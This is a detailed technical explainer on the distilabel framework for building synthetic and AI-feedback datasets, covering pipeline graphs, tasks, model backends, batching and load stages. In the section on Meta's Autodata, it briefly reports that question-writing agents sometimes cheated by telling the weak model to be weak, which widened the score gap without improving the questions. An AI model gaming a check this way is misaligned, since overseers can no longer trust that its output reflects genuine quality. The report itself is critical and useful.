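# Distilabel pipelines: steps, tasks, language-model backends and execution

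## What distilabel is and how its pipelines are defined

Distilabel is an open-source Python framework for building datasets with language models. Developers can use it to generate synthetic data, which is training or test data written by a model instead of a person, and to collect AI feedback, which consists of ratings, rankings or critiques from a model instead of a human annotator. Many projects need both. For example, two models might answer the same question and a third model score the answers, after which a developer trains a new model to prefer the kind of answer that scored higher.

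*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for using synthetic data: models can write cases that real text seldom contains, spare developers slow manual labelling, and potentially produce harder problems than those people have written.

Work on distilabel began in 2023 at Argilla, a company that also makes a data-review tool called Argilla. The project's citation entry credits Álvaro Bartolomé Del Canto, Gabriel Martín Blázquez, Agustín Piqueres Lajarín and Daniel Vila Suero. Early versions supported at most two language models, a "generator" that wrote text and a "labeller" that judged it. This was enough for many preference datasets, in which each row holds a better and a worse answer to the same instruction. It was too rigid for methods such as DEITA, which selects training examples by complexity, quality and diversity and needs several models with other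 processing in between. *Distilabel* (2024), Argilla's April announcement of version 1.0, gives this rigidity as the reason for rewriting the library from scratch.

Since version 1.0, users define a distilabel workflow as a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each node is a step that processes data, and each arrow carries one step's output to the next. The arrows must never lead back to an earlier step. The pipeline is the object that holds and runs the graph, and it can contain any number of models, including none. The announcement mentions a drawback of this design. Because steps run in parallel, a pipeline with several models on the user's own hardware may need more computing power at once.

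### Four kinds of node

Data moves through the graph in batches. A batch is a list of Python dictionaries, each dictionary is one row, and its keys are the column names. An ordinary step receives a batch and returns rows. On the way it may add or remove columns, drop rows or add new ones. A user can write one in a few lines:

```python
from distilabel.steps import StepInput, step
from distilabel.typing import StepOutput

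@step(inputs=["generation"], outputs=["length"])
def AnswerLength(inputs: StepInput) -> StepOutput:
    for row in inputs:
        row["length"] = len(row["generation"])
    yield inputs
```

(The imports matter. Argilla's *Steps for processing data* warns that validation or saving will fail if the user puts the type names in quotation marks or imports them only for type checking, and then does both in its own examples. The plain form above heeds the warning.)

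The other kinds of node differ in what they receive, or in whether they call a model.

| Kind | What it receives | What it returns | Typical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A batch of rows from each predecessor | Rows with changed columns, or more or fewer rows | Grouping two answers |
| GeneratorStep | Nothing from other steps | The first rows of the pipeline | Loading a dataset |
| GlobalStep | All rows at once, after its predecessors have finished | Rows, as for a Step | Removing duplicates |
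| Task | Rows, from which it builds prompts | The rows plus columns parsed from the model's replies | Answering or rating |

A GlobalStep is useful for removing duplicates, because two identical instructions may be in different batches, and a step that handles one batch at a time would never compare them. The kinds of step also overlap: a task that generates instructions without any input, such as `MagpieGenerator`, has no predecessor, so it is also a generator step.

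### A running example

Suppose a developer has 100 instructions and wants to know which of two models answers them better. Models A and B each answer every instruction. A grouping step puts the two answers into one row, and model C rates them. The rated rows then go to a formatter that prepares them for preference training and to Argilla, where people can review them.

```python
from distilabel.models import OpenAILLM
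from distilabel.pipeline import Pipeline
from distilabel.steps import (
    FormatTextGenerationDPO, GroupColumns,
    LoadDataFromDicts, PreferenceToArgilla,
)
from distilabel.steps.tasks import TextGeneration, UltraFeedback

rows = [{"instruction": text} for text in instructions]  # 100 strings

with Pipeline(name="compare-two-models") as pipeline:
    load = LoadDataFromDicts(name="load", data=rows)
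    answer_a = TextGeneration(name="answer_a", llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-a"))
    answer_b = TextGeneration(name="answer_b", llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-b"))
    group = GroupColumns(
        name="group",
        columns=["generation", "model_name"],
        output_columns=["generations", "model_names"],
    )
    rate = UltraFeedback(name="rate", llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-c"))
    to_dpo = FormatTextGenerationDPO(name="to_dpo")
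    to_argilla = PreferenceToArgilla(
        name="to_argilla", num_generations=2, dataset_name="two-models"
    )

    load >> [answer_a, answer_b] >> group >> rate >> [to_dpo, to_argilla]
```

"model-a", "model-b" and "model-c" are placeholders, and `OpenAILLM` is one of many backend classes through which a task can reach a model.

The `with Pipeline(...)` line opens a Python context manager, and every step the user creates inside the indented block joins that pipeline automatically. The steps stay unconnected until the last line. There, `load >> answer_a` has the same effect as `load.connect(answer_a)`, and a list stands for parallel branches, so the line replaces seven separate calls to `connect`. The source code in Argilla's *Step* shows that each `>>` makes its connections and then returns the value on its right. The next `>>` continues from that value, which is why the chain reads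 from left to right.

Both answering tasks write to a column named `generation`. `GroupColumns` receives one list of rows from each task and merges them, so each merged row contains a list of the two answers under `generations` and a list of the two models under `model_names`. A single prompt to model C can then include both answers.

### The contract between steps

Steps fit together only if the columns match, so every step declares the columns it needs and the columns it will produce. For the running example the declarations look like this:

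| Step | Columns it needs | Columns it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `load` | none | `instruction` |
| `answer_a`, `answer_b` | `instruction` | `generation`, `model_name` |
| `group` | `generation`, `model_name` | `generations`, `model_names` |
| `rate` | `instruction`, `generations` | `ratings`, `rationales`, `model_name` |

When the user starts a run, distilabel compares these declarations along the graph before any step processes a row. Argilla's *Execute Steps and Tasks in a Pipeline* describes an error that new users are likely to meet. The example pipeline loads a dataset with the columns `prompt`, `completion` and `meta` from the Hugging Face Hub, a public platform for datasets and models. `TextGeneration` needs a column called `instruction`, but the dataset stores that text in `prompt`, so the run stops with an error that lists the step, the missing column and the three available columns.

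One extra argument on the loader repairs it:

```python
load = LoadDataFromHub(
    name="load",
    repo_id="my-team/my-instructions",
    output_mappings={"prompt": "instruction"},
)
```

The user could instead leave the loader unchanged and give the task `input_mappings={"instruction": "prompt"}`. In both dictionaries, the key is the step's own name for the column and the value is the name used in the rest of the pipeline, which is why the two look reversed.

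In the running example, the loader is the better place for the fix. Models A, B and C and the formatter all need the instruction, so input mappings would repeat the same argument on each of these steps. Input mappings make more sense when only one step needs a different column name, because their effect is local. Distilabel renames the column, runs the step and then restores the old name. If the row already had a different column called `instruction`, Distilabel restores its value too.

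A declaration lists column names and, optionally, whether each column is required. It cannot specify types or content, so a column full of empty strings would pass the check, as would a `prompt` column that the user had renamed but that held something other than instructions.

### Trying, running and saving

After the column check, a user can test the pipeline with `pipeline.dry_run()`, which accepts the same arguments as a real run but processes a single row unless the user asks for a larger batch. That is enough to reveal errors the column check cannot detect, such as a wrong access key or a rating that distilabel cannot parse. In the running example, the dry run makes three model calls instead of 300.

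A full run looks like this:

```python
if __name__ == "__main__":
    settings = {
        "llm": {"generation_kwargs": {"temperature": 0.7, "max_new_tokens": 512}}
    }
    distiset = pipeline.run(
        parameters={"answer_a": settings, "answer_b": settings}
    )
```

Runtime parameters are settings that the user can supply when the run starts, without changing the graph. Here they include temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the limit on answer length. Argilla's *Quickstart* passes the loader's dataset name at run time but notes that it could equally go in the step's definition, so Argilla's page on steps is too strict in describing runtime parameters as available *only* when the run starts.

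The outer keys in `parameters` must match the step names exactly. The complete example at the end of Argilla's pipeline guide breaks this rule. Step names may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so the example replaces the dot in "gemini-1.0-pro" with a hyphen when it names a step after that model, but it keeps the dot in `parameters`. As a result, the temperature intended for that model never reaches it. Distilabel has logged a warning about unknown parameters since version 1.1.

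A user can also write the pipeline to a file with `pipeline.save("pipeline.yaml", format="yaml")` and rebuild it with `Pipeline.from_yaml("pipeline.yaml")`. JSON works the same way. The command line accepts such a file, or a web address that leads to one, together with new runtime parameters:

```
distilabel pipeline run --config pipeline.yaml \
    --param answer_a.llm.generation_kwargs.temperature=0.2
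```

One saved pipeline file on Hugging Face contains the module and class name of the backend, the settings of the task, and the full wording of the prompt templates. The prompts are probably the most useful part for working out how a dataset was made. The file refers to classes by name but does not contain their code, so anyone who loads a pipeline with a custom step like `AnswerLength` also needs the step's Python source.

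### Routing batches to some of the successors

By default, every successor receives every batch. A routing function changes this by taking the list of downstream step names and returning only the names of the steps that should get the current batch.

The feature arrived in version 1.1 along with a ready-made function, `sample_n_steps`. The release notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel* reproduces, say that it makes the original UltraFeedback method easier to replicate. In that method a few models drawn at random from a larger pool answer each instruction, and a further model rates the answers. The resulting dataset contains many different pairings of models without the expense of asking every model everything. With two more answering tasks for models D and E, the running example would need only this change:

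```python
from distilabel.pipeline import sample_n_steps

load >> sample_n_steps(2) >> [answer_a, answer_b, answer_d, answer_e] >> group
```

The pipeline draws two models once per batch, so every row in a batch goes to the same two. If the loader sends the 100 instructions in batches of 50, there are only two draws, and some models may receive no instructions. Reproducing UltraFeedback faithfully therefore requires very small batches.

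In distilabel, a routing function chooses which steps receive each batch. It is given only the step names, not the rows, so it can choose at random or in rotation but cannot send difficult instructions to a stronger model. Argilla's guide says routing sends batches onward "based on certain conditions", which could suggest otherwise. To route rows by difficulty, a user has to connect both branches and begin each with a step that drops the rows meant for the other.

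### What "acyclic" rules out

Suppose the developer now wants to send every answer rated below 4 back to model A, together with C's critique, until the answer is good enough. The developer can't do this by adding an arrow from `rate` to `answer_a`, because `answer_a` already leads to `rate` through `group`. The new arrow would create a cycle, which a DAG cannot contain.

If the number of rounds is known in advance, the developer can write them out as separate steps: answer, rate, revise, rate again. The graph stays acyclic, but every row passes through every round, even if its first answer was fine.

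Another option is to put the repetition inside a single task, as distilabel's `EvolInstruct` does. It implements a method from the WizardLM paper, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a simple instruction to make it more demanding. The task does this in a Python `for` loop. In each round it picks one of several rewriting prompts at random, inserts the latest version of the instruction, calls the model and uses the reply as the starting point for the next round. In the pipeline, the task is a single node that receives `instruction` and returns `evolved_instruction`. Before version 1.0, the task rewrote each instruction only once, and Argilla's documentation advised users who wanted several rewrites to repeat the instructions in the dataset.

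`EvolInstruct` rewrites every row a fixed number of times, set beforehand by the user with `num_evolutions`, and doesn't check whether a rewrite is an improvement. Because the body of a task is plain Python, a developer could write a custom task that keeps rewriting each row until its score is high enough. Rows that finish early would then wait for the slowest row in their batch.

The remaining option is to put the loop outside the pipeline. `run` accepts a dataset directly, so a script can send back only the rows that failed. In outline, where `build_pipeline` returns a fresh copy of the example from the answering tasks to `rate`, without a loader:

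```python
if __name__ == "__main__":
    accepted, pending = [], dataset
    for attempt in range(5):
        result = build_pipeline().run(dataset=pending, use_cache=False)
        rated = result["default"]["train"]
        accepted.append(rated.filter(lambda r: max(r["ratings"]) >= 4))
        failed = rated.filter(lambda r: max(r["ratings"]) < 4)
        if len(failed) == 0:
            break
        pending = failed.select_columns(["instruction"])
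```

This version generates new answers from scratch. Including the critique would require another column and a different prompt. Setting `use_cache=False` prevents distilabel from returning the cached answers that just failed. The approach is flexible, but the loop is in a script that the saved YAML file does not describe, and each round must reload the steps.

Other frameworks put the loop in the graph. Pradhan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *SyGra*, describe a tool from the software company ServiceNow in which an arrow can carry a condition written in Python. The condition decides where the data goes next, and the next node may be an earlier one. SyGra also lets users package part of a graph and reuse it elsewhere. (The paper still calls these graphs DAGs, which is hard to square with the loops.)

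The SyGra paper includes a table comparing the tool with distilabel and three others. It credits distilabel with full support for complex flows, quality tagging, agents and asynchronous execution, partial support for multimodal input, and no support for low-code authoring, a graphical editor or reusable subgraphs. SyGra's own developers chose the table's rows, so it is weak evidence about which framework is better. It also omits loops, arguably the most important difference here. The lack of reusable subgraphs may matter little to a Python programmer, since an ordinary function can create and connect the same group of steps wherever it is needed. The paper's experiment times only SyGra, on a simple two-node workflow, so it doesn't show how its speed compares with distilabel's.

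Meta's Autodata system gives some idea of how useful a real loop is. An agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next action, prompts a second model to write an exam question about a computer science paper. A weak and a strong model both try to answer it, and a judge scores their answers. The agent accepts the question only if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak one stays below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise it sends back feedback on what went wrong and prompts for a new question from a different angle. The agent's prompt, printed in full in Meta's April 2026 post *Autodata*, repeats the instruction to "go back to step 1 with feedback" after each kind of failure.

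Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average, and some took more than ten, so a graph with a fixed number of rounds is poorly suited to the process. Kulikov and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 1,300 of these questions and another on 1,300 questions written in a single pass. On a held-out set of the harder questions, the model trained on accepted questions scored 0.632 and the one trained on single-pass questions scored 0.500, up from 0.366 before training. On the easier, single-pass questions, they scored 0.774 and 0.727 respectively, up from 0.630.

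This is decent evidence for generating many candidates and being strict about which to keep. It is less clear that the feedback was essential. The single-pass questions went through the same quality check but did not have to show a gap between the weak and the strong model, so the comparison mixes the effect of revising with the effect of selecting. An acyclic pipeline can do the selecting by generating seven questions per paper, scoring them all and dropping the failures. It would waste some model calls on papers where the first question was good enough, and it could not use failed questions to improve later ones.

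In a distilabel pipeline, the developer writes the prompt templates and connects the steps before the run, and the models inside the tasks cannot change either. This is one advantage of a fixed graph over an agent that runs its own loop. Meta's post reports that such agents sometimes cheated, for example by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question.

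## How tasks call language models

Three of the seven steps in the running example, `answer_a`, `answer_b` and `rate`, are tasks. Each task builds a prompt, sends it to a model through a backend, and parses the reply into columns.

### One row through a task

Without error handling and record-keeping, the method that processes a batch comes down to a few lines. This version simplifies the source code in Argilla's *Task*:

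```python
prompts = [self.format_input(row) for row in batch]
outputs = self.llm.generate_outputs(inputs=prompts, **settings)
for row, output in zip(batch, outputs):
    columns = self.format_output(output["generations"][0], row)
    new_rows.append({**row, **columns, "model_name": self.llm.model_name})
```

Suppose one row has the instruction "What's the capital of Spain?". In `answer_a`, `format_input` turns it into a list of chat messages in the format that OpenAI's API uses. Here the list has a single message, with the role "user" and the instruction as its content. The backend sends this to model A and returns a dictionary with the generated text and some statistics, normally the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the prompt and in the reply. `TextGeneration` needs hardly any parsing, so `format_output` just puts the text in the `generation` column. The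 finished row looks like this:

```python
{
    "instruction": "What's the capital of Spain?",
    "generation": "The capital of Spain is Madrid.",
    "model_name": "model-a",
    "distilabel_metadata": {
        "raw_input_answer_a": [...],  # the chat messages
        "raw_output_answer_a": "The capital of Spain is Madrid.",
        "statistics_answer_a": {"input_tokens": 13, "output_tokens": 7},
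    },
}
```

The rating task, `UltraFeedback`, puts the instruction and both answers into one prompt and asks model C to judge them on a chosen `aspect`, such as truthfulness or an overall rating that Argilla added to the original method. Model C replies with a single text, from which `format_output` must extract two numbers and two explanations for the lists `ratings` and `rationales`. The task also writes model C's name to `model_name`. In the running example, this doesn't overwrite the names of A and B, because `group` has already stored them under `model_names`.

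A developer can inspect the prompt before paying for any calls. Since version 1.4, calling `rate.load()` and then `rate.print()` displays the prompt with placeholders for the instruction and answers.

### When a reply cannot be parsed

If model C's output doesn't follow the requested format, `format_output` may raise an exception. Distilabel then logs a warning, sets all the task's output columns except `model_name` to `None`, and continues. The row stays in the dataset, so the developer has to filter out rows with missing ratings later.

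Distilabel keeps the raw reply in `distilabel_metadata` if `add_raw_output` is on. Argilla's reference describes the default as `False`, but the code below the description sets it to `True`. Another setting, `add_raw_input`, keeps the prompt. If parsing fails, a developer can often use the raw reply to fix the parser and recover the rating without calling the model again. However, Distilabel doesn't save token counts for replies it fails to parse, so the recorded total will understate the cost of a run.

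When a task builds a new row, its columns overwrite existing columns of the same name, including `distilabel_metadata`. In the current code, the metadata from `rate` therefore appears to replace any from the answering tasks before it. The answers are still in `generations`, but the prompts and token counts for A and B may be lost. A dry run is a quick way to check.

A rating can parse successfully and still be wrong, because the parser only needs a number in the right place for each answer. In Argilla's example for `UltraFeedback`, the instruction is "How much is 2+2?" and the two answers are "4" and "and a car". The first answer is rated 1 and the second 5, although the explanations describe the first as correct and the second as irrelevant. Either the model or the person who wrote up the example made the mistake.

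### Several replies to one prompt

With `num_generations=3`, a task requests three replies to each prompt and returns three rows, each with a copy of the instruction. If the developer also sets `group_generations=True`, the task returns one row with a list of three replies. `UltraFeedback` needs a list, so a developer who wants to compare two answers from the *same* model can leave out the grouping step:

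```python
answer_a = TextGeneration(
    name="answer_a",
    llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-a"),
    num_generations=2,
    group_generations=True,
    output_mappings={"generation": "generations", "model_name": "answer_model"},
)
load >> answer_a >> rate
```

The second mapping stops `rate` from overwriting model A's name. The comparison is useful only if the replies differ, which usually requires a temperature above zero and an open-ended instruction. In the demonstration in Argilla's *Tasks for generating and judging with LLMs*, all three generations are "The capital of Spain is Madrid."

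### What a backend provides

Tasks can work with many models because all backends have the same basic interface. According to Argilla's *LLM*, a new backend needs a `load` method, a `model_name` and a `generate` method. `load` prepares the model, for example by creating a client for a remote service or reading weights into memory. Pipelines call `load` automatically, but a developer running a task on its own has to call it first. `generate` takes a list of prompts and returns one dictionary of texts and statistics for each prompt.

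Settings such as temperature go in a dictionary called `generation_kwargs`. Distilabel passes its entries to the backend's generation method as keyword arguments, so the permitted settings are whatever that method accepts. The command line supplies every value as text, so Argilla's *Executing Tasks with LLMs* recommends the `validate_call` decorator, which converts "0.2" to a number and rejects values of the wrong type.

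### Where the model runs

The largest practical difference between backends is the location of the model.

| Location | Backends | Who provides the memory | How prompts run in parallel | Who assigns the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remote service | `OpenAILLM`, `AnthropicLLM`, `InferenceEndpointsLLM`, `LiteLLM` | The provider, who charges for use | One asynchronous request per prompt | The provider |
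| The step's own process | `vLLM`, `TransformersLLM`, `LlamaCppLLM`, `MlxLLM` | The user, for each task | `vLLM` and `TransformersLLM` pass the whole batch to the local library; `LlamaCppLLM` and `MlxLLM` run one prompt at a time | Distilabel or the user, depending on the backend |
| A separate vLLM server | `ClientvLLM` | Whoever runs the server, once for all tasks | Asynchronous requests, which the server combines | Whoever starts the server |

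`InferenceEndpointsLLM` is for models that Hugging Face hosts, and `LiteLLM` uses a library that gives many providers a common interface. For remote services, distilabel starts a request for every prompt in the batch and then waits for all the replies, so one slow reply delays the whole batch. With batches of 50, `answer_a` can have 50 requests open at once while `answer_b` has another 50. The shared code has no separate limit on simultaneous requests, so a smaller batch is the simplest way to stay within a provider's rate limit.

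Argilla's *OpenAILLM* lists defaults of six retries and a 120-second timeout. If a request still fails, the error interrupts the whole batch. Distilabel's fallback method then fills the output columns with `None` for every row in the batch, including rows whose requests succeeded. With smaller batches, fewer rows lose their outputs this way.

Local models have no per-token charge, but they run in the user's own memory. Distilabel runs steps in child processes and each task loads its own backend, so two tasks that use the same 16 GB model need about 32 GB. If A, B and C are three different local models, all three may have to fit in memory at once, unless the user divides the pipeline into load stages.

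The `vLLM` class uses the vLLM engine, which processes many prompts together on a GPU. If its `cuda_devices` setting is `"auto"`, distilabel assigns GPUs using a shared record of which model has which GPU. The user can also list particular GPUs, and distilabel logs a warning if one of them is unavailable. `LlamaCppLLM` has an `n_gpu_layers` setting, where -1 puts every layer of the model on the GPU. `MlxLLM` runs on Apple's M-series chips, whose processor and GPU share memory, so it has no separate GPU memory to manage.

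`ClientvLLM` is useful when several tasks need to share a model. Someone starts a vLLM server outside distilabel and chooses its GPUs, and each task connects to the server's address. If model A also acted as the judge, one copy of it could handle all the calls. The server keeps running between pipeline runs, which saves loading time but occupies its GPUs until someone stops it.

### Structured output

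Requiring the model to answer in a fixed format can prevent many parsing failures. Distilabel does this with the Outlines library for `TransformersLLM`, `vLLM` and `LlamaCppLLM`. The user supplies either a regular expression or a JSON schema, which lists the required fields and their types. Before the model chooses each token, Outlines blocks every token that would break the format.

This requires access to the model's token scores during generation, which Argilla's *Structured data generation* says API backends do not offer directly. For several of these backends, distilabel uses the Instructor library, which sends the schema with the request, checks the reply and can ask again if the reply does not fit. This guarantee is weaker, and every retry means paying for the prompt again. OpenAI's older JSON mode is weaker still because it ensures valid JSON but not the right fields. The prompt must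 also explicitly ask for JSON.

(`InferenceEndpointsLLM` is a confusing case. Argilla's guide uses it to demonstrate Instructor, but the code for tasks puts it in a separate branch from the Instructor backends.)

Some tasks come with a schema. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes lists one for `UltraFeedback` among the additions in version 1.4, and the developer can turn it on with one argument:

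```python
rate = UltraFeedback(
    name="rate",
    llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-c"),
    use_default_structured_output=True,
)
```

According to the release notes that Safety CLI reproduces, version 1.2 introduced a `StructuredGeneration` task that takes a schema from each row, for data in which every row needs a different format.

A schema cannot prevent every failure. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a JSON object, the output still can't be parsed. A schema that asks for two numbers would also accept the ratings of 1 and 5 for the arithmetic question.

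### Offline batch generation

Building a dataset is rarely urgent, and some providers charge less for work that can wait. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers 50% lower costs and a 24-hour turnaround. Distilabel has supported it since version 1.4:

```python
answer_a = TextGeneration(
    name="answer_a",
    llm=OpenAILLM(model="model-a", use_offline_batch_generation=True),
)
```

On the first run, the backend sends the prompts to OpenAI, receives job identifiers and raises a special exception. The pipeline catches the exception, saves the identifiers in its cache and stops. When the developer later reruns the same script, the backend uses the saved identifiers to check whether the jobs have finished. If they have, it downloads the replies and the pipeline continues to the next step. If not, the pipeline stops again and the developer can rerun the script later.

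A developer can leave the script running by setting `offline_batch_generation_block_until_done=60`, which makes it check every 60 seconds whether the jobs are done. Pressing Ctrl+C stops the wait without losing the jobs.

Offline batch generation depends on the cache. Argilla's *Offline Batch Generation* warns that with caching off, a second run submits the prompts again and the user pays twice. The retry loop in the previous section deliberately turned caching off, so it would need a different design to use offline batch generation.

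Offline generation also turns the task into a global step, which waits for all its rows because the provider needs them together. If model C also used the Batch API, its jobs could not start until the earlier answers had arrived, so the developer might wait up to 24 hours twice. Offline generation works only with task classes that declare support for it, and distilabel raises an error for the others.

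### A backend made of other backends

`MixtureOfAgentsLLM` combines several models, but a task calls it like a single backend. A group of "proposer" models answers the prompt, and an "aggregator" writes the final reply from their answers. With more than one round, the proposers receive the previous round's answers before answering again. The method relies on the finding that models often write better answers when given those of other models, even weaker ones.

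The example in Argilla's *MixtureOfAgentsLLM* has three proposers and two rounds, which makes seven model calls per prompt. If model A in the running example were such a mixture, answering 100 instructions would take 700 calls instead of 100. The task receives only the aggregator's text, so a developer who wants to keep the intermediate answers for preference training would do better to give each model its own task, as the running example does.

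### How interchangeable the backends are

For plain text, changing the model is easy, but its settings may also need to change. Suppose the developer replaces `OpenAILLM` with `AnthropicLLM` in `answer_b`. The run in the previous section set `max_new_tokens` to 512 for both answering tasks. The `AnthropicLLM` code in Argilla's *LLM Gallery* uses the name `max_tokens` instead and does not accept `max_new_tokens`, so the calls would fail. If the developer deleted the setting, the default limit of 128 tokens would cut off many answers mid-sentence, and the comparison of A and B would partly measure the length limit.

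Some backends can get several replies in a single request by passing `num_generations` to the provider, but `AnthropicLLM` sends the whole prompt again for each reply. Token counts depend on the model and on how the backend counts them. The same five-word question about Spain has 13, 18 and 43 input tokens in different Argilla examples.

Other features are available on only some backends. When version 1.5 introduced image input, the developers had updated and tested just `InferenceEndpointsLLM` and `OpenAILLM` for it. Tasks that use a model's internal representations, such as `GenerateEmbeddings`, need an optional method called `get_last_hidden_states`. (Argilla's guide to writing backends leaves off the final "s", so a developer who copies it will define a method that distilabel never calls.)

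The common interface lets a developer switch backends without rewriting the pipeline, but each new backend still needs a dry run and a check of its settings. These checks matter most when a developer is comparing models, because the effects of different default settings can be mistaken for differences in model quality.

### Keeping up with the providers

A backend class is an adapter to external software and can break when that software changes. Version 1.5.0 added `MlxLLM`, and version 1.5.1 adjusted it to work with a newer version of Apple's library. Version 1.5.2 fixed `LiteLLM`'s asynchronous client. Version 1.4.2 fixed a bug that made `TransformersLLM` send prompts without the chat formatting that conversational models learn in training. Users could easily have missed this bug because the models still produce text without that formatting.

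As of October 2024, `AnthropicLLM` loaded only models listed in the installed version of Anthropic's Python package. To use a newer model, a user had to update that package, even if Anthropic's service would have accepted the request. `OpenAILLM` is more adaptable because its `base_url` setting can point to any server that follows OpenAI's API.

Distilabel's documentation does not always match its current code. Before version 1.5, backends returned plain lists of text, and the guide to structured output still reads replies with `result[0][0]` instead of the current `result[0]["generations"][0]`. Custom backends written before version 1.5 also need to be updated to return the new format.

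Adapters like these need steady maintenance, but distilabel's published releases have provided little. Version 1.5.3 came out in early 2025 and was still the latest on the Python package index in Argilla's listing of May 2026. According to a notice in Argilla's README, the original authors have moved on to other projects, and community members have joined to maintain distilabel and prepare the next release. These new maintainers are taking over a project in which the four credited authors made more than 80% of the 777 recorded commits.

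The README directs users to the `develop` branch for recent fixes, and that branch is ahead of the published package. For example, the branch's documentation includes structured output through Outlines for `MlxLLM`, which Argilla's *MlxLLM* does not list for version 1.5.3. The branch can change at any time, so a developer who installs from it should record the exact commit. Otherwise, someone who later rebuilds the dataset may run different code under the same version number.

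## Batches, stages and caching when a pipeline runs

In a distilabel run, the developer's script is the main process, and each loaded step runs in a child process. Steps exchange rows only through the main process, which receives every batch, sends it to the next step and saves a record of progress.

### From `run()` to the finished dataset

The source code in Argilla's *Pipeline* follows this order:

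1. Distilabel sets the runtime parameters. This comes first because a new setting, such as a different temperature, affects which cached outputs it can reuse.
2. It validates the graph, including the columns, required parameters and batch sizes.
3. It restores the batch manager from the cache or creates a new one. The batch manager records which rows are waiting for each step and which batches each step has finished.
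4. If a restored batch manager has no work left, distilabel returns the saved dataset immediately.
5. Otherwise, it starts the child processes and loads the steps, including any local models.
6. Batches move through the graph. Distilabel writes the output of the leaf steps, which are the steps with no successor, to files in the Parquet table format.
7. After the last batch, it reads these files into a Distiset, the dataset object that `run` returns.

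A dry run follows the same path with caching off, but `dry_run` replaces the loader's whole entry in `parameters` with a batch size. If the developer supplied the dataset's name there, the name is lost, and it's still missing if the script passes the same dictionary to `run` afterwards. The code also doesn't restore the loader's old batch size. It is safer to put the dataset's name in the step's definition and set the batch size explicitly for the full run.

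### Following 100 instructions

Suppose the loader in the running example sends 10 rows at a time and every other step accepts 5:

```python
names = ["answer_a", "answer_b", "group", "rate", "to_dpo", "to_argilla"]
sizes = {name: {"input_batch_size": 5} for name in names}
sizes["load"] = {"batch_size": 10}

distiset = pipeline.run(parameters=sizes)
```

| Step | Rows per batch | Batches | Model calls |
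|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| `answer_a` | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| `answer_b` | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| `group` | 5 from each branch | 20 | 0 |
| `rate` | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| `to_dpo`, `to_argilla` | 5 | 20 each | 0 |

Model C makes one call per pair of answers. Batch size doesn't change the total of 300 calls, only how many rows travel together.

The loader produces rows on request. When its first batch arrives, the main process copies the 10 rows into a buffer for each answering task, splits each copy into two batches of 5 and puts them in the tasks' input queues. All steps return their results through one shared output queue. When `answer_a` returns a batch and its buffer is empty, the main process requests another batch from the loader.

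Different steps can therefore work at the same time, with model C rating early answers while A and B write later ones. A large batch size delays this. If `group` accepted 50 rows instead of 5, model C could not start until both A and B had answered 50 instructions.

### Matching answers from two branches

Model A may be much faster than model B. The batch manager keeps a separate buffer for each branch and sends `group` a batch only when both buffers contain the next five rows, so A's answers wait for B's. Sequence numbers help the manager keep batches in order.

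`GroupColumns` then pairs the rows by position, without checking that their instructions match. If a custom step in A's branch dropped the seventh row, `GroupColumns` would pair A's answer to instruction 8 with B's answer to instruction 7, and every later pair would be wrong too. It is therefore unsuitable for merging branches that each drop different rows.

Routing functions complicate the matching because some branches never receive a given batch. Distilabel has to record where it sent the batch and advance the sequence number expected from the other branches. Otherwise the grouping step could wait forever. A May 2024 commit message in Argilla's code repository describes a deadlock of this kind. Version 1.1.0 fixed it, along with a problem of batches arriving out of order.

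Other fixes concerned lost or mismatched data. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, version 1.1.0 also corrected branches that fell out of alignment after an empty batch, and version 1.4.0 fixed a missing batch when the last one arrived early. These bugs are arguably worse than a deadlock, because the run can finish and return a dataset that looks correct. Counting the output rows would reveal a missing batch, but finding mismatched pairs requires reading some of the rows.

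### Steps that need every row

Suppose the developer adds a GlobalStep called `dedup` between `load` and the answering tasks to remove duplicate instructions. Distilabel waits for all 100 rows and passes them to `dedup` together.

Loading the later steps during this wait would waste memory, so Distilabel divides the run into load stages, sets of steps that it holds in memory together. Here `load` is in the first stage, `dedup` in the second and the remaining six steps in the third. A stage starts only when the previous one has finished.

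The position of the global step affects how many model calls the pipeline makes and how fast it runs. Placed before the answering tasks, the step saves three model calls for every duplicate it removes. If it came after `group`, it would save only the rating call, and model C could not start until A and B had written all 200 answers.

When an ordinary step fails on a batch, it normally leaves empty values in that batch and continues. A global step receives all the rows in one batch, so its failure usually stops the pipeline. The exception is a global step that has no successors and is not at the last level of the graph. If that step fails, distilabel logs the error and continues.

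### Two models on one GPU

By default, distilabel loads all the steps together if the graph has no global step. Suppose A and B are local models that need 16 GB each, and the computer has one GPU with 24 GB. The developer can use `load_groups` to put them in different stages:

```python
groups = [["load", "answer_a"], ["answer_b"]]

stages, _ = pipeline.get_load_stages(load_groups=groups)
for number, steps in enumerate(stages):
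    print(number, steps)

distiset = pipeline.run(load_groups=groups)
```

Each inner list names steps that distilabel should load together, separately from the rest. The printed stages should be `load` with `answer_a`, then `answer_b`, then the other four steps. B's instructions stay in its queue while A runs, and A's answers stay in the buffer for `group` while B runs. If model C is also local, it is the only model on the GPU in the last stage.

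(The example in Argilla's *Load groups and execution stages* prints the stages for one group and then runs the pipeline with a different one. It is better to store the groups in a variable, as above.)

Distilabel rejects load groups that it cannot schedule. For example, `answer_a` and `rate` cannot share a load group that leaves out the `group` step, because rows pass through that step between them. A step can be in only one load group, and a global step must have a load group to itself.

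A shorter option is `load_groups="sequential_step_execution"`, which gives every step its own stage.

| Setting | Stages in the running example | Answering and rating models in memory at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | A, B and C |
| The two groups above | 3 | One |
| `"sequential_step_execution"` | 7 | One |

Both settings solve the memory problem, but the models no longer run in parallel. The sequential setting also makes the formatter wait until every rating is finished, although formatting uses almost no memory.

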